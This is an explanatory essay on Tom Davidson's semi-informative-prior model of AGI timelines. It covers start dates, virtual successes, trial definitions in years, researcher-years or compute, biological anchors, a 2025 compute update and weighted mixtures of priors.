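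Davidson starts from judgements about 30, 50 or 100 years of effort and chooses the first-trial probability that makes the formula agree with them. The objection would be serious if forecasters had to estimate the chance of success in the first year directly, but this method doesn't require that. Someone who finds a 1/300 chance for 1956 meaningless can think about the median wait instead.

It is also possible to choose a different first trial without changing the forecast. A footnote in the copy of the report published by Open Philanthropy gives an example. Suppose that one person counts attempts at AGI from 5000 BC, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, and treats all the years before 1956 as equivalent to 139 modern ones because technology progressed so slowly. By 1956 the 139 failures have lowered this person's estimate to 1/239. Another person who starts counting in 1956 with a first-trial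 probability of 1/239 will make exactly the same forecasts from then on. They disagree about when the first trial took place, but it makes no difference, because they agree about the chance of success in 1956. (The footnote's general formula multiplies the earlier failures by v when it should divide by v, but the example is correct because v is 1.)

Davidson defines a trial as a calendar year of sustained research and development, so a year in which nobody does any research doesn't count. The centuries before anyone tried to make an electric light, including those of the ancient Greeks, would therefore be no evidence of how hard it was to make one.

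The reader is right that the chance of success was not constant, as Davidson grants. But an inventor in 1800 did not know when the necessary materials and techniques would become available, and so had reason to give success a modest chance in each decade. The objection is stronger when a forecaster knows that something essential is missing and will take years to develop. Changing N won't fix the forecast then, because an N large enough to make success seem very unlikely in the next few years would make it seem nearly as unlikely in the following decades.

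## Choosing the start date and how much past failure counts

Davidson defines the start date as a time before which failure is weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. Only failures after that date count towards n in the formula 1/(N + n/v). A forecaster who thinks a goal was out of reach until some prerequisite arrived can therefore choose a later start date to exclude the earlier years. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how much the counted failures lower the estimate.

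The right start date depends on the goal. Davidson would start much earlier for turning lead into gold than for AGI, because people have been trying to make gold for much longer.

### Candidate dates for AGI

Davidson mostly uses 1956 as the start date but also considers four others. The table gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 for two first-trial probabilities, with calendar-year trials and v = 1.

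| Start date | Reason for choosing it | Failed years by 2020 | Chance from 1/50 | Chance from 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | People were already trying to automate parts of their work | about 7,000 | 0.23% | 0.22% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols | 370 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 1945 | Engineers built the first digital computer | 75 | 11% | 4.1% |
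| 1956 | AI research became a field | 64 | 12% | 4.2% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable | 20 | 19% | 4.8% |

Excluding 5000 BC, the choice of start date changes the forecast by a factor of five if the first-trial probability is 1/50, but only by a factor of two if it is 1/300. Someone who starts at 1/300 expects a long run of failures, so the number of past failures they count affects their forecast less.

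Starting in 1956 instead of 1945 makes little difference to the forecast. Davidson suggests 1966 for people who think AI research had no chance of success in its first ten years, but that also changes little, raising the 1/300 forecast only from 4.2% to 4.3%. He admits that this is a crude fix, because the chance of success would have risen gradually rather than jumping from zero to its highest value.

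Davidson chose 2000 as a start date because it was roughly the first year in which $1 billion would buy machines capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, his colleague Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. If AGI needs that much, researchers before 2000 could not have built it however good their ideas were, and their failure is no evidence that the remaining work is hard. But this argument depends on a comparison between computers and brains, which is the kind of evidence a semi-informative prior is supposed to leave out.

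### Why ancient years count for less

The argument for starting in 5000 BC is that AGI would automate all human work, and people have been trying to automate parts of their work since the first societies. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a failed trial reduces the forecast to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability.

That figure is misleading because it assumes that AGI was as likely to arrive in any given year of the Bronze Age as in 1990. Epoch AI notes that a constant yearly chance is especially hard to accept for very early start dates. Technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so an ancient year should count as only a small fraction of a trial.

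Davidson tries three ways of setting that fraction:

- World population. Twice as many people should make about twice as much technological progress.
- Economic growth, meaning the percentage increase in gross world product that year. This is a better indicator of technological progress than population, but harder to measure for ancient times.
- Technological progress in the leading countries, for which he uses the percentage growth of French GDP per person. He chose France because it has usable data and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. This is the most relevant measure and the most uncertain.

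He scales each measure so that the years from 1956 to 2020 have an average weight of 1. The results for a start date of 5000 BC are as follows, again with v = 1:

| Weighting | Trials before 1956 | Chance by 2036 from 1/2 | From 1/100 | From 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 168 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Economic growth | 220 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Technological progress | 139 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
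| No weight before 1956 | 0 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% |

Almost 7,000 years amount to between 139 and 220 trials, so the average year before 1956 counts for only 2% or 3% of a modern one. The three measures agree quite well considering how different they are and how poor the ancient data must be.

The column for 1/2 is useful for isolating the effect of past failure, though 1/2 is too high to be a believable first-trial probability. It includes no initial doubt, so the low forecasts in that column come entirely from the record of failure. Even counting all of human history, that record only lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to between 5% and 7%, or to about 3% or 4% with v = 0.5. Davidson uses results like these against the argument that AGI must be very unlikely soon because people have failed to build it for so long. A sceptic can only reach a forecast of 1% by having thought the goal extremely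 hard from the start.

### Trading the start date against the first-trial probability

The choice of start date is less arbitrary than it looks, because an early date has the same effect as a later one with a lower first-trial probability, as in the earlier example of counting from 5000 BC. For example, if v = 1, a forecaster who starts early with N = 10 and sees ten failures ends up with the same beliefs as one who starts after those ten trials with N = 20 and has seen no failures.

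The proof uses the two parameters of the beta distribution, α and β. The value of α is v, and since the first-trial probability 1/N is α/(α + β), β equals v(N − 1). The early forecaster therefore begins with α = 1 and β = 9. Each failure adds one to β, so after ten failures the early forecaster has α = 1 and β = 19, the same values the late forecaster starts with. The two then have the same distribution over p, so they must agree about everything that depends on p. Both put the chance of success on the next trial at 1/20, and another ten failures would take both to 1/30.

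For other values of v, the same steps show that n failures increase N to N + n/v. With v = 1, starting in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 139 failed trials before 1956 is the same as starting in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/439. This is well within the range of 1/1000 to 1/100 that Davidson already favours for a 1956 start.

An early start rules out the top of that range. N can't be less than 1, because a probability can't exceed 100%. With v = 1, counting 139 failures before 1956 therefore makes N at least 140 by then, which excludes first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/50 in 1956. Davidson treats very early start dates as a reason to avoid his highest forecasts.

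But it would be a mistake to take N from his main reference class and also count the ancient failures. That class is about how often scientific fields achieve their aims once serious work has begun. It ignores the earlier years when people wanted to fly and cure diseases but had no fields devoted to these goals. Counting such years only for AGI would make it look harder than the goals in the class for no good reason. A forecaster who uses this class should start in 1956, while one who compares AGI with ancient ambitions such as immortality should start much earlier.

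The equivalence also shows that a late start date can be a strong assumption. With v = 1, starting in 2000 at 1/50 is the same as starting in 1956 at 1/6 and counting the 44 failures in between. Davidson thinks anything above 1/50 would be hard to justify for 1956, and 1/6 is far above that. The 19% forecast in the first table is defensible only if the failures before 2000 were uninformative, so it depends on the hardware argument. A late start at 1/300 is much easier to defend, since it is equivalent to starting in 1956 at 1/256.

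### Virtual successes

A larger v represents more confidence, before anyone tries, about how hard the goal is. Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed Davidson's work, connected this to reference classes. If the goal clearly belongs to one class whose members are about equally hard, v should be large, but if it might belong to any of several classes of varying difficulty, v should be small.

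Davidson suggests choosing v with a thought experiment. Suppose you initially gave AGI a 1/100 chance of arriving in the next year, then learned that 50 years of research had failed, and later that another 50 had. What should your estimate be at each point?

| Virtual successes | After 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
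| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

With v = 0.1, the estimate falls much too fast. If the yearly chance were 1/100, the probability of 50 failures in a row would be about 60%, so those failures are no reason to cut the estimate to a sixth of its initial value. The estimate falls this fast because the initial distribution puts most of the probability on values of p very close to zero, and a small chance that the goal is quite easy raises the average to 1/100. Fifty failures nearly eliminate that chance. This distribution would make sense for someone who knew that AGI was either very easy or very hard, but nothing in the evidence Davidson allows suggests that it is.

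With v = 10, 100 years of failure lower the estimated yearly chance of success only from 1/100 to 1/110. If the yearly chance were 1/100, a run of 100 failures would have a probability of only 37%, which is low enough that the estimate should fall further. Such a small change would suit a forecaster who had seen many very similar projects and so knew in advance how hard this one was.

Davidson finds the results for v = 1 the most reasonable, followed by those for 0.5, and would be surprised if many people preferred a value far outside the range from 0.5 to 2. He has two lesser reasons for staying between 0.5 and 1. He thinks p is more likely to be below 1/10,000 than in the next interval of the same width. This requires v to be at most 1, because otherwise the distribution falls to zero as p approaches zero. Setting v to 1 also makes the median wait N − 1 trials, which is convenient and could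 serve as a tiebreaker.

All of this rests on intuition. AI Impacts' conjecture data provide some evidence about v, and they suggest a larger value. The curve that fits them has the same half-life regardless of a conjecture's age, and the framework reproduces this only as v approaches infinity. Davidson rejects infinite v for AGI because he thinks 10,000 years of failure should surely lower an initial estimate of 1/300.

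The conjecture data are only weak evidence against his range. The number of mathematicians has grown, so old conjectures may have received more attention per year as they aged, which would hide a falling chance of success per unit of work. Also, someone forecasting AGI doesn't know which class it belongs to, as they would with a conjecture. Still, the data are a reason to prefer v = 1 to v = 0.5. The choice makes little difference for AGI. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a 1956 start, the chance by 2036 is 3.6% for v = 0.5, 4.2% for v = 1 and 5.2% for infinite v.

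Changing v may also be a reason to change N. Suppose a reference class suggests a 50% chance of success within 100 years. With v = 1 this requires a first-trial probability of about 1/100, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9%. Switching to v = 0.5 without changing N lowers the forecast to 6.4%, but it also lowers the chance of success in the first century to 43%, which no longer matches the class. Restoring the 50% takes a first-trial probability of about 1/68, and the forecast becomes 7.3%. (Davidson makes this point with 1/50 as a rough match, which gives 8.0% and overstates how far the two changes cancel.)

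### "Unsolved for Y years, so expect Y more"

Davidson thinks a popular rule of thumb based on Laplace's rule usually underestimates how long a problem will stay unsolved. Under this rule of thumb, a problem unsolved for Y years will stay unsolved for about another Y.

The rule that a problem will take about as long again as it already has ignores how hard the problem looked at the start. If the chance of success in the first year seemed to be 1/N and the problem is still open after Y years, the median further wait is N − 1 + Y years (for v = 1), but the rule leaves out N − 1. For AGI in 2020, with N = 300, the median further wait is 363 years, nearly six times the 64 years that the rule gives. The rule is a good approximation only when Y is much larger than N, meaning that the problem has already taken far longer than expected at the outset. For example, if N is 20 and the problem is still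 open after 400 years, the median further wait is 419 years, close to the rule's estimate of 400.

The other reason is that v may be less than 1. After a long record of failure, N hardly matters, and the chance of success in the next year is close to v/Y. With v = 0.5 this is 1/(2Y), which Davidson paraphrases as expecting the problem to last about another 2Y years on average. But 2Y is only the reciprocal of the next year's chance. To find the median wait, we need the chance that the next m years all fail, which in this case is approximately

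√(Y/(Y + m))

This equals one half when Y/(Y + m) is one quarter, so the median further wait is about 3Y. The median is easy to confuse with the reciprocal of the yearly chance because both are about Y when v = 1. When v = 0.5, the reciprocal is about 2Y. If the yearly chance stayed at 1/(2Y), the median would be about 1.4Y, but the actual median is longer because the chance falls as failures accumulate.

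So a problem that has been open for a very long time has a 29% chance of being solved within another Y years if v = 0.5, compared with 50% if v = 1. The general formula is 1 − 2⁻ᵛ. (Davidson's appendix prints it as 1 − α/2, where α stands for v, which is correct for v = 1 but would give 75% for v = 0.5.) AGI is far from this long-run case in his framework. With N = 300 and v = 0.5, the median further wait in 2020 is about 640 years, whereas the long-run median of 3Y would be 192 years.

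The popular rule can also give too long an estimate of the wait if effort is growing. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post that introduced Davidson's work, pointed out that many more people are interested in the timing of AI towards the end of the period between the first idea of AI and its creation. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling time before AI arrives. Someone who regards themselves as a random member of this group should then expect AI within about one doubling time, however many years have already passed.

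Whether anyone should reason as if they were a random member of such a group is debatable, but counting work instead of years leads to a similar conclusion. If the cumulative research on a problem doubles every ten years, the next ten years will contain as much work as all the years before. "As much again" then means ten years, even for a problem that has been open for a century. This assumes that a year of one researcher's work counts the same whenever it is done.

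## Counting trials in years, researcher-years or compute

Switching from yearly to monthly trials should not change a forecast, because both count time, but switching to researcher-years can, and should if research effort has been growing. Davidson calls a change of trial definition trivial if it doesn't affect the ratio of trials between any two periods. The 16 years after 2020 contain a quarter as many trials as the 64 years before, whether a trial lasts a month or a year. If a trial is a fixed amount of research, those 16 years may contain several times as many trials as the earlier 64, because far more people now work on AI.

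### Dividing time more finely

Choosing N to match a chance of success over a fixed period, such as 25% in a century, makes the length of a trial irrelevant. Sevilla and Erdil also make it irrelevant, but without any judgement about difficulty. They imagine a region where seismologists have recorded no earthquakes for ten years. The chief seismologist treats the decade as one trial, and Laplace's rule gives her a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Her assistant uses ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. The two disagree because their priors gave a quiet decade different chances, 1/2 for her and 1/11 for him.

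If they divide the decade into k trials, the answer is (k + 1)/(2k + 1), which approaches 1/2 as k grows. The same limit works for other periods. After a time T without success, the chance of a further time t without success is

T/(T + t)

Sevilla and Erdil call this the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule. For AGI in 2020, it gives a 64/80 chance of no success by 2036, and so a 20% chance of success. The rule is the same as the simplest Pareto curve that Fallenstein and Mennen proposed.

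Sevilla and Erdil also approach the problem through an unknown rate λ, the average number of events per unit of time. Someone who knows nothing about λ should have the same prior whether they measure it per month or per year. The only prior with this property is proportional to 1/λ. The area under that curve is infinite, and it remains infinite after any period without a success, so the prior gives no usable forecast for an unprecedented event. They fix this by adding one virtual success, which makes the prior flat. At a given rate, the chance of no success during T is e^(−λT). Updating the flat prior on a period T without success, then averaging the chance of no success during a further period t over the updated distribution, gives T/(T + t) again.

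The time-invariant rule, like the original, is far too optimistic early on. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

Taking the same limit in Davidson's formula, with v = 1, gives

(M + T)/(M + T + t)

where M is the median wait expected at the start. The time-invariant rule is the special case where M is zero. With M at 299 years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%, as before. Sevilla and Erdil regard Davidson's approach as a solid choice when reference classes are available, though they would like a more rigorous way of choosing v. They recommend their own rule as a quick estimate. For AGI, leaving out M makes the forecast almost five times as high.

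### Why not count each researcher-year?

The most obvious way to account for growing effort is to count each year of one researcher's work as a trial. This has strange consequences if the field grows exponentially. If M is the median number of researcher-years needed and v = 1, the chance of success by the time the total reaches R researcher-years is R/(M + R).

Suppose R grows by 11% a year, which is Davidson's central estimate for AI. Once R is much larger than M, the chance of success in the next year settles at 1 − 1/1.11, or about 10%. Each year of failure makes a single researcher-year look less likely to succeed, but the next year contains enough additional researcher-years to cancel this out. After a thousand years of failure, the forecast for the following year would still be 10%, which Davidson considers unreasonable.

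Counting researcher-years also makes the forecast too confident about when success will come. R/(M + R) rises from 25% to 75% as R grows from M/3 to 3M. At 11% a year, this ninefold increase takes 21 years, so a forecaster who claims to have little idea how hard AGI is gives it a 50% chance of arriving in a particular 21-year window. With calendar-year trials and N = 300, the corresponding window is almost 800 years long.

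Counting researcher-years doesn't always give a higher near-term forecast than counting calendar years. Suppose a forecaster chooses M so that the chance of AGI in the first century is 25%, still with 11% growth. The chance in the first 64 years is 0.8%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance in the next 16 years is 3.2%, lower than the calendar-year figure of 4.2%. If it still hasn't arrived, the chance in the last 20 years of the century is 22%. Nearly all of the 25% falls in those last years because most of the work takes place then.

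### Counting percentage increases

Davidson instead defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He derives this from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is positive, and new ideas get harder to find if it is negative.

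Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating over time gives A^(1−φ)/(1 − φ) on the left and δR on the right, since adding up the number of researchers over time gives the total number of researcher-years. Solving for A gives

A = kR^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ)

and k is another constant. This step requires φ to be less than 1. A 1% increase in R then multiplies A by 1.01^m, whatever the value of R. If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2, and every 1% increase in research raises the level of technology by 2.01%. Davidson's last assumption is that each 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It follows that each 1% increase in R does too.

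There is good evidence that φ is less than 1. If φ were 1, technology would grow at a rate of δL, in proportion to the number of researchers. But during the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially, while technology grew at a roughly constant rate.

The assumption about A has less support. Davidson argues that it reflects uncertainty over several orders of magnitude about how much progress AGI requires. He also has the impression that major breakthroughs don't become more common with each successive 1% of progress. Someone who thought that equal absolute increases in A were equally likely to produce AGI would count trials differently. If φ were 0, this person would be back to counting individual researcher-years. (Davidson's appendix says that this follows without mentioning the condition on φ, but A is proportional to R only when φ is 0.)

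Davidson also tried a compromise in which the number of trials in a year depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers working that year. This allows for diminishing returns to adding researchers within a year, but not from one year to the next. He found the results plausible but saw no simple way to derive them from the growth model.

Counting percentage increases gives early work a lot of weight. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years counts as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Some research must also have happened before the start date, because an increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. A forecaster studying a very young field therefore has to decide how much earlier work to count, and this decision can greatly change the number of past trials.

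If a field grows at a steady rate, it gets the same number of trials every year, as it would if trials were counted in calendar years. If its workforce stops growing, each year adds a smaller percentage to the total than the last, and trials become rarer. Few people now work on turning lead into gold, so this definition would give alchemy very few trials in the coming decades.

This makes very long waits much more likely. Davidson considers a case in which the number of AI researchers grows by 4.3% a year until the field is 150 years old, then stays constant. With his central inputs, the chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years is 41%, compared with about 0.02% for calendar-year trials. Few people will have firm views about a wait of a million years, but the difference is a reason to consider when growth will stop before using this definition for the distant future.

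### Converting from calendar years

A first-trial probability of 1/300 per year can't be used directly when each trial is a 1% increase in research. Davidson estimates how fast research fields normally grow and chooses a new first-trial probability that gives the same forecast as calendar years at that rate. This is simpler than looking up how many researcher-years other ambitious goals required. If AI research grows faster than normal, more trials take place each year and the forecast rises.

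For normal growth he uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11%, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers over the two decades before 2019. The conversion works as follows:

1. At 4.3% growth, the total number of researcher-years increases by 1% about 4.2 times a year (ln 1.043/ln 1.01). The median wait of 299 years therefore becomes about 1,265 trials.
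2. At 11% growth, there are about 10.5 trials a year, or 2.5 times as many.
3. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159 years of normal research, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40.
4. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or about 8%.

The forecast doesn't rise by the full factor of 2.5, because the faster growth also adds failures to the past. Davidson's sources suggest growth rates from 3% to 21%, which give the following forecasts:

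| Growth of AI research per year | Trials compared with normal growth | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.7 times | 3.2% |
| 7% | 1.6 times | 6.0% |
| 11% | 2.5 times | 7.9% |
| 16% | 3.5 times | 9.7% |
| 21% | 4.5 times | 11% |

With v = 1 and a start date of 1956, no steady growth rate can raise the forecast above 20%. At any steady rate, the next 16 years contain a quarter as many trials as the previous 64. Faster growth means more trials, which makes the initial 299 matter less, so the forecast approaches 16/80, Laplace's original answer. The forecast can exceed that limit only if growth accelerates or the start date is later.

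AI's growth rate is uncertain, and none of Davidson's sources directly measures growth in the number of researchers. Attendance at the largest conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. In OECD data, AI publications grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year in the last decade of that period.

The normal rate is just as uncertain. Ideally it would be the average growth of the fields that Davidson used to set the first-trial probability, but he uses the growth rate of American research as a whole. If those fields grow at 8.6%, near the top of the range for individual fields, the central forecast falls from 8% to 5.1%. A forecaster who chose 1/300 with rapidly growing fields in mind has already accounted for some of AI's growth and shouldn't count it again.

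The model also leaves out any evidence that a field's growth provides about its progress. People may have moved into AI because earlier work was going well, which would be a further reason to raise the forecast. Davidson regards this omission as a drawback of all his researcher-year definitions.

His range for this type of trial is 2% to 15%, with a central estimate of 8%. The low figure is based on a first-trial probability of 1/1000 per year and 7% growth, and the high figure on 1/100 and 16%. All of these estimates count only human researchers, which could be a serious omission for alignment if AI systems do much of the research.

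### Counting compute

Davidson's third option is to count compute, the amount of computation used to develop AI systems. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. A trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson would have preferred to count the total compute used in AI research, but found it harder to measure and forecast. The growth model is the same one used for researcher-years, with the largest amount of compute replacing the total number of researcher-years.

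To get a first-trial probability, Davidson needs to compare the effect of more compute with that of more research. He defines X as the number of doublings of the largest training run that have the same chance of producing AGI as one doubling of total research. He estimates X from an OpenAI study of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. At 11% growth a year, total research doubled about once in that time. This suggests X is about 5.5, and he uses 5. He concedes that a semi-informative prior isn't strictly allowed to use evidence about AI progress. He also notes that X could be higher, because researchers contribute in ways the study didn't measure, such as by finding new architectures.

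X converts compute into years of normal research. At 4.3% growth, total research doubles every 16.5 years. With X = 5, each doubling of compute is equivalent to 3.3 years of normal research, and each tenfold increase to 10.9 years.

Davidson starts the count in 1956 with a training run costing $1. By 2020, the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and the largest run, which trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million and used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute used in the largest run had therefore grown by 17.7 orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to 193 years of normal research.

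For 2036 he assumes that the price will fall by another factor of 100. He considers a conservative case, in which the largest run costs $100 million, and an aggressive case, in which it costs $100 billion. The conservative case adds 3.3 orders of magnitude, equivalent to 36.5 years, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 36.5/(299 + 193 + 36.5), or 7%. The aggressive case adds 6.3 orders of magnitude and gives about 12%.

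A lower X makes compute more important and raises the forecast. The two spending cases give 13% and 22% with X = 1, and 4.4% and 8.1% with X = 10. The choice of X therefore affects the forecast at least as much as the level of spending does, but Davidson estimates X from a single benchmark.

### Biological anchors

Davidson also estimates how much compute AGI might need by comparing it with biological processes. This departs further from the idea of a semi-informative prior, and he doesn't literally believe any of the hypotheses, but he includes them to check the other results. The hypotheses are as follows:

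- **Lifetime learning.** At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. The hypothesis gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time the largest run reaches this level.
- **Evolution.** Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimates that the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The hypothesis gives AGI a 50% chance by this level.
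- **Brain debugging.** Developers would need to run a brain-sized system for at least two weeks to find its faults, which takes about 10²¹ FLOP at the same rate. The hypothesis gives AGI no chance below this level, so it supplies a late start date.

He uses the first hypothesis with a start date of 1956 and combines the other two. Averaged over the two levels of spending, the lifetime model gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 and the evolutionary model gives about 17%. The evolutionary model's forecast is higher because of its start date, even though AGI needs much more compute under that model. GPT-3 was only 2.5 orders of magnitude above the brain-debugging level, so the model includes very few failures. The lifetime model gave AGI nearly a 50% chance of arriving by 2020, so the fact that it didn't arrive lowers that model's estimate a great deal.

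Davidson offers another model for people who are confident that AGI will need no more compute than evolution did. The usual formula handles such upper limits badly because of its long tail. To make AGI 90% likely within 20 orders of magnitude of the start, it must make AGI 50% likely within the first 2.2. The alternative model spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP and reserves the other 20% for higher amounts. The resulting probability of AGI by 2036 is 15% in the conservative case and 29% in the aggressive case.

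Giving equal weight to these three models and the one based on X produces Davidson's central estimate of 15% for compute trials, with a range of 2% to 25%. The central estimate is nearly four times the calendar-year figure, but some of the difference comes from putting half of the weight on models with a late start date rather than from counting compute. The model based on X has an early start date and gives only about 10%.

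### The compute forecast against events

The conservative case implies that the largest training run in 2036 will use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3, an increase of 3.2 orders of magnitude out of the 3.3 that the conservative case allowed by 2036. Trials are percentage increases in compute, so they are counted on a logarithmic scale, and about 97% of those expected by 2036 had taken place by 2025.

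The table repeats this calculation for the aggressive case and for spending of $1 billion, which Davidson used in his final central estimate. The last two columns use X = 5 and a first-trial probability of 1/300 per year. The figures are calculated from Davidson's assumptions and Epoch's estimate, and do not appear in this form in either source.

| Top spending by 2036 | Largest run in 2036 (FLOP) | Share of trials completed by Grok 4 | Chance of AGI by 2036, from 2020 | Chance remaining after Grok 4 |
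|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 97% | 7% | 0.2% |
| $1 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁷ | 74% | 9% | 2.3% |
| $100 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁹ | 51% | 12% | 6.1% |

In the conservative case, the largest run grows by only 0.21 orders of magnitude a year after 2020, slower than the average of 0.28 from 1956 to 2020. The actual rate from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was about 0.64. Davidson noted that spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, but he still gave the conservative case slightly more weight than the aggressive one.

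The true figure for the largest run may already be higher. *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Spud each used about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the number of chips each company probably had. That would exceed the conservative level for 2036. But companies often keep these figures secret, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. Epoch also labels some of its estimates speculative, including 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4. Large errors would make little difference here. If Grok 4 had used half as much compute as Epoch estimates, 88% of the conservative case's trials would still have taken place.

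Anyone using the compute prior now needs to treat these trials as failures. The conservative forecast of 7% mostly covered the years up to 2025, so using it for 2025 to 2036 would count the same trials twice. Keeping the conservative limit and updating on the failures gives 0.2%, which is no better because it assumes that the largest run will hardly grow for a decade.

The failures are weak evidence that AGI is harder than Davidson thought. In the model with X = 5, they lower the chance of success per trial by only about 7%. The number of trials still to come matters much more. Epoch finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. While that growth continues, the model puts the chance of AGI at about 1.4% a year, compared with 0.3% when trials are calendar years. The largest training run would reach the aggressive level for 2036 around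 the start of 2030.

Growth in training compute may well slow before 2036. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018, and growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could respond by using more chips. A forecast to 2036 therefore depends on how long companies can keep increasing the size of their largest runs. That depends on money and chip supply, which can't be predicted from the prior.

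The largest run may also be a poor measure of effort. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies use a lot of compute for experiments to find better training methods. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If a company uses its compute for experiments instead of a record-breaking run, it adds no trials under Davidson's definition, however much it learns.

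Total compute would avoid this problem, and better data on it are becoming available. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving their models. These estimates are closer to the measure Davidson wanted, but a forecaster would have to subtract the compute that serves customers and find another way to estimate the number of trials before these companies existed.

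Davidson thinks that compute and researcher-years use more information than calendar years but require more speculative assumptions, such as the value of X. He finds these considerations about equally persuasive and gives each of the three trial definitions the same initial weight.

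## Combining several priors, and goals that are compound or impossible

A forecaster who starts by giving several update rules equal weight should revise those weights as evidence comes in. Some rules made AGI likely by 2020 and others made it unlikely, so 64 years of failure are evidence about which rule to trust. A hyperprior is a set of weights over update rules that the forecaster revises in this way. Failure lowers the estimate within each rule and also shifts weight toward the rules that made AGI unlikely, and both changes lower the forecast.

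The forecaster revises the weights by ordinary Bayesian updating, multiplying each rule's weight by the probability that the rule gave to the observed failures, then rescaling the weights to add up to 100%. In an example from a footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy of the report, two rules start with equal weights, and one gave failure a 50% chance while the other gave it 25%. After the failure, their weights become 67% and 33%.

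### Revising the weights

In one example, Davidson gives equal weight to three rules with first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, using calendar-year trials from 1956 and v = 1. If a rule's first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance that the first n trials all fail is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). For 64 failures, this is 9/73, 99/163 and 999/1,063. Since the rules started with equal weights, dividing each of these figures by their sum gives the new weights. The forecast for 2036 is the average of the three rules' forecasts, weighted accordingly.

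| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 7% | 18% | 1.3 points |
| 1/100 | 61% | 36% | 8.9% | 3.3 points |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 56% | 1.5% | 0.8 points |

The total is 5.4%. If the weights were fixed at one third each, the total would be 9.5%, and nearly two thirds of that would come from the 1/10 rule, under which the actual record had only a 12% chance.

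Revising the weights matters much less when all the rules give fairly low probabilities. With equal initial weights on 1/100 and 1/1000, the ends of Davidson's preferred range, revision lowers the forecast only from 5.2% to 4.4%. With 1/1000 and 1/10,000, it lowers the forecast from 0.82% to 0.80%, because 64 years of failure were likely under both rules and so barely shift the weights.

A mixture of rules also lowers its estimate faster after failures than a single rule with the same starting estimate. The average first-trial probability in the three-rule example is about 1/27. After 64 failures, a single rule that started at 1/27 with v = 1 would give the next year a chance of 1/91, but the mixture gives it 1/267. A single rule would need a v of about 0.27 to fall that far. Someone who chose v to get a sensible overall response to failure should therefore raise it a little when adding a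 hyperprior, by only about 0.2 according to Davidson.

The initial weights must not reflect the failures, or the forecaster will count those failures twice. A forecaster can give Laplace's rule little initial weight because ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year, which people already knew in 1956, but not because AGI did not arrive in 1957.

The same method works for rules that count different kinds of trial. Davidson pairs a calendar-year rule that starts at 1/300 in 1956 with each of several alternatives in turn, giving each alternative an initial weight of 50%. The two compute rules in the table assume that the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 billion.

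| Alternative rule | Forecast with fixed weights | Forecast with revised weights | Weight on the alternative in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years growing at 11% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 44% |
| Compute, with X = 1 | 13% | 8.3% | 23% |
| Compute, based on evolution, with a late start | 13% | 14% | 55% |

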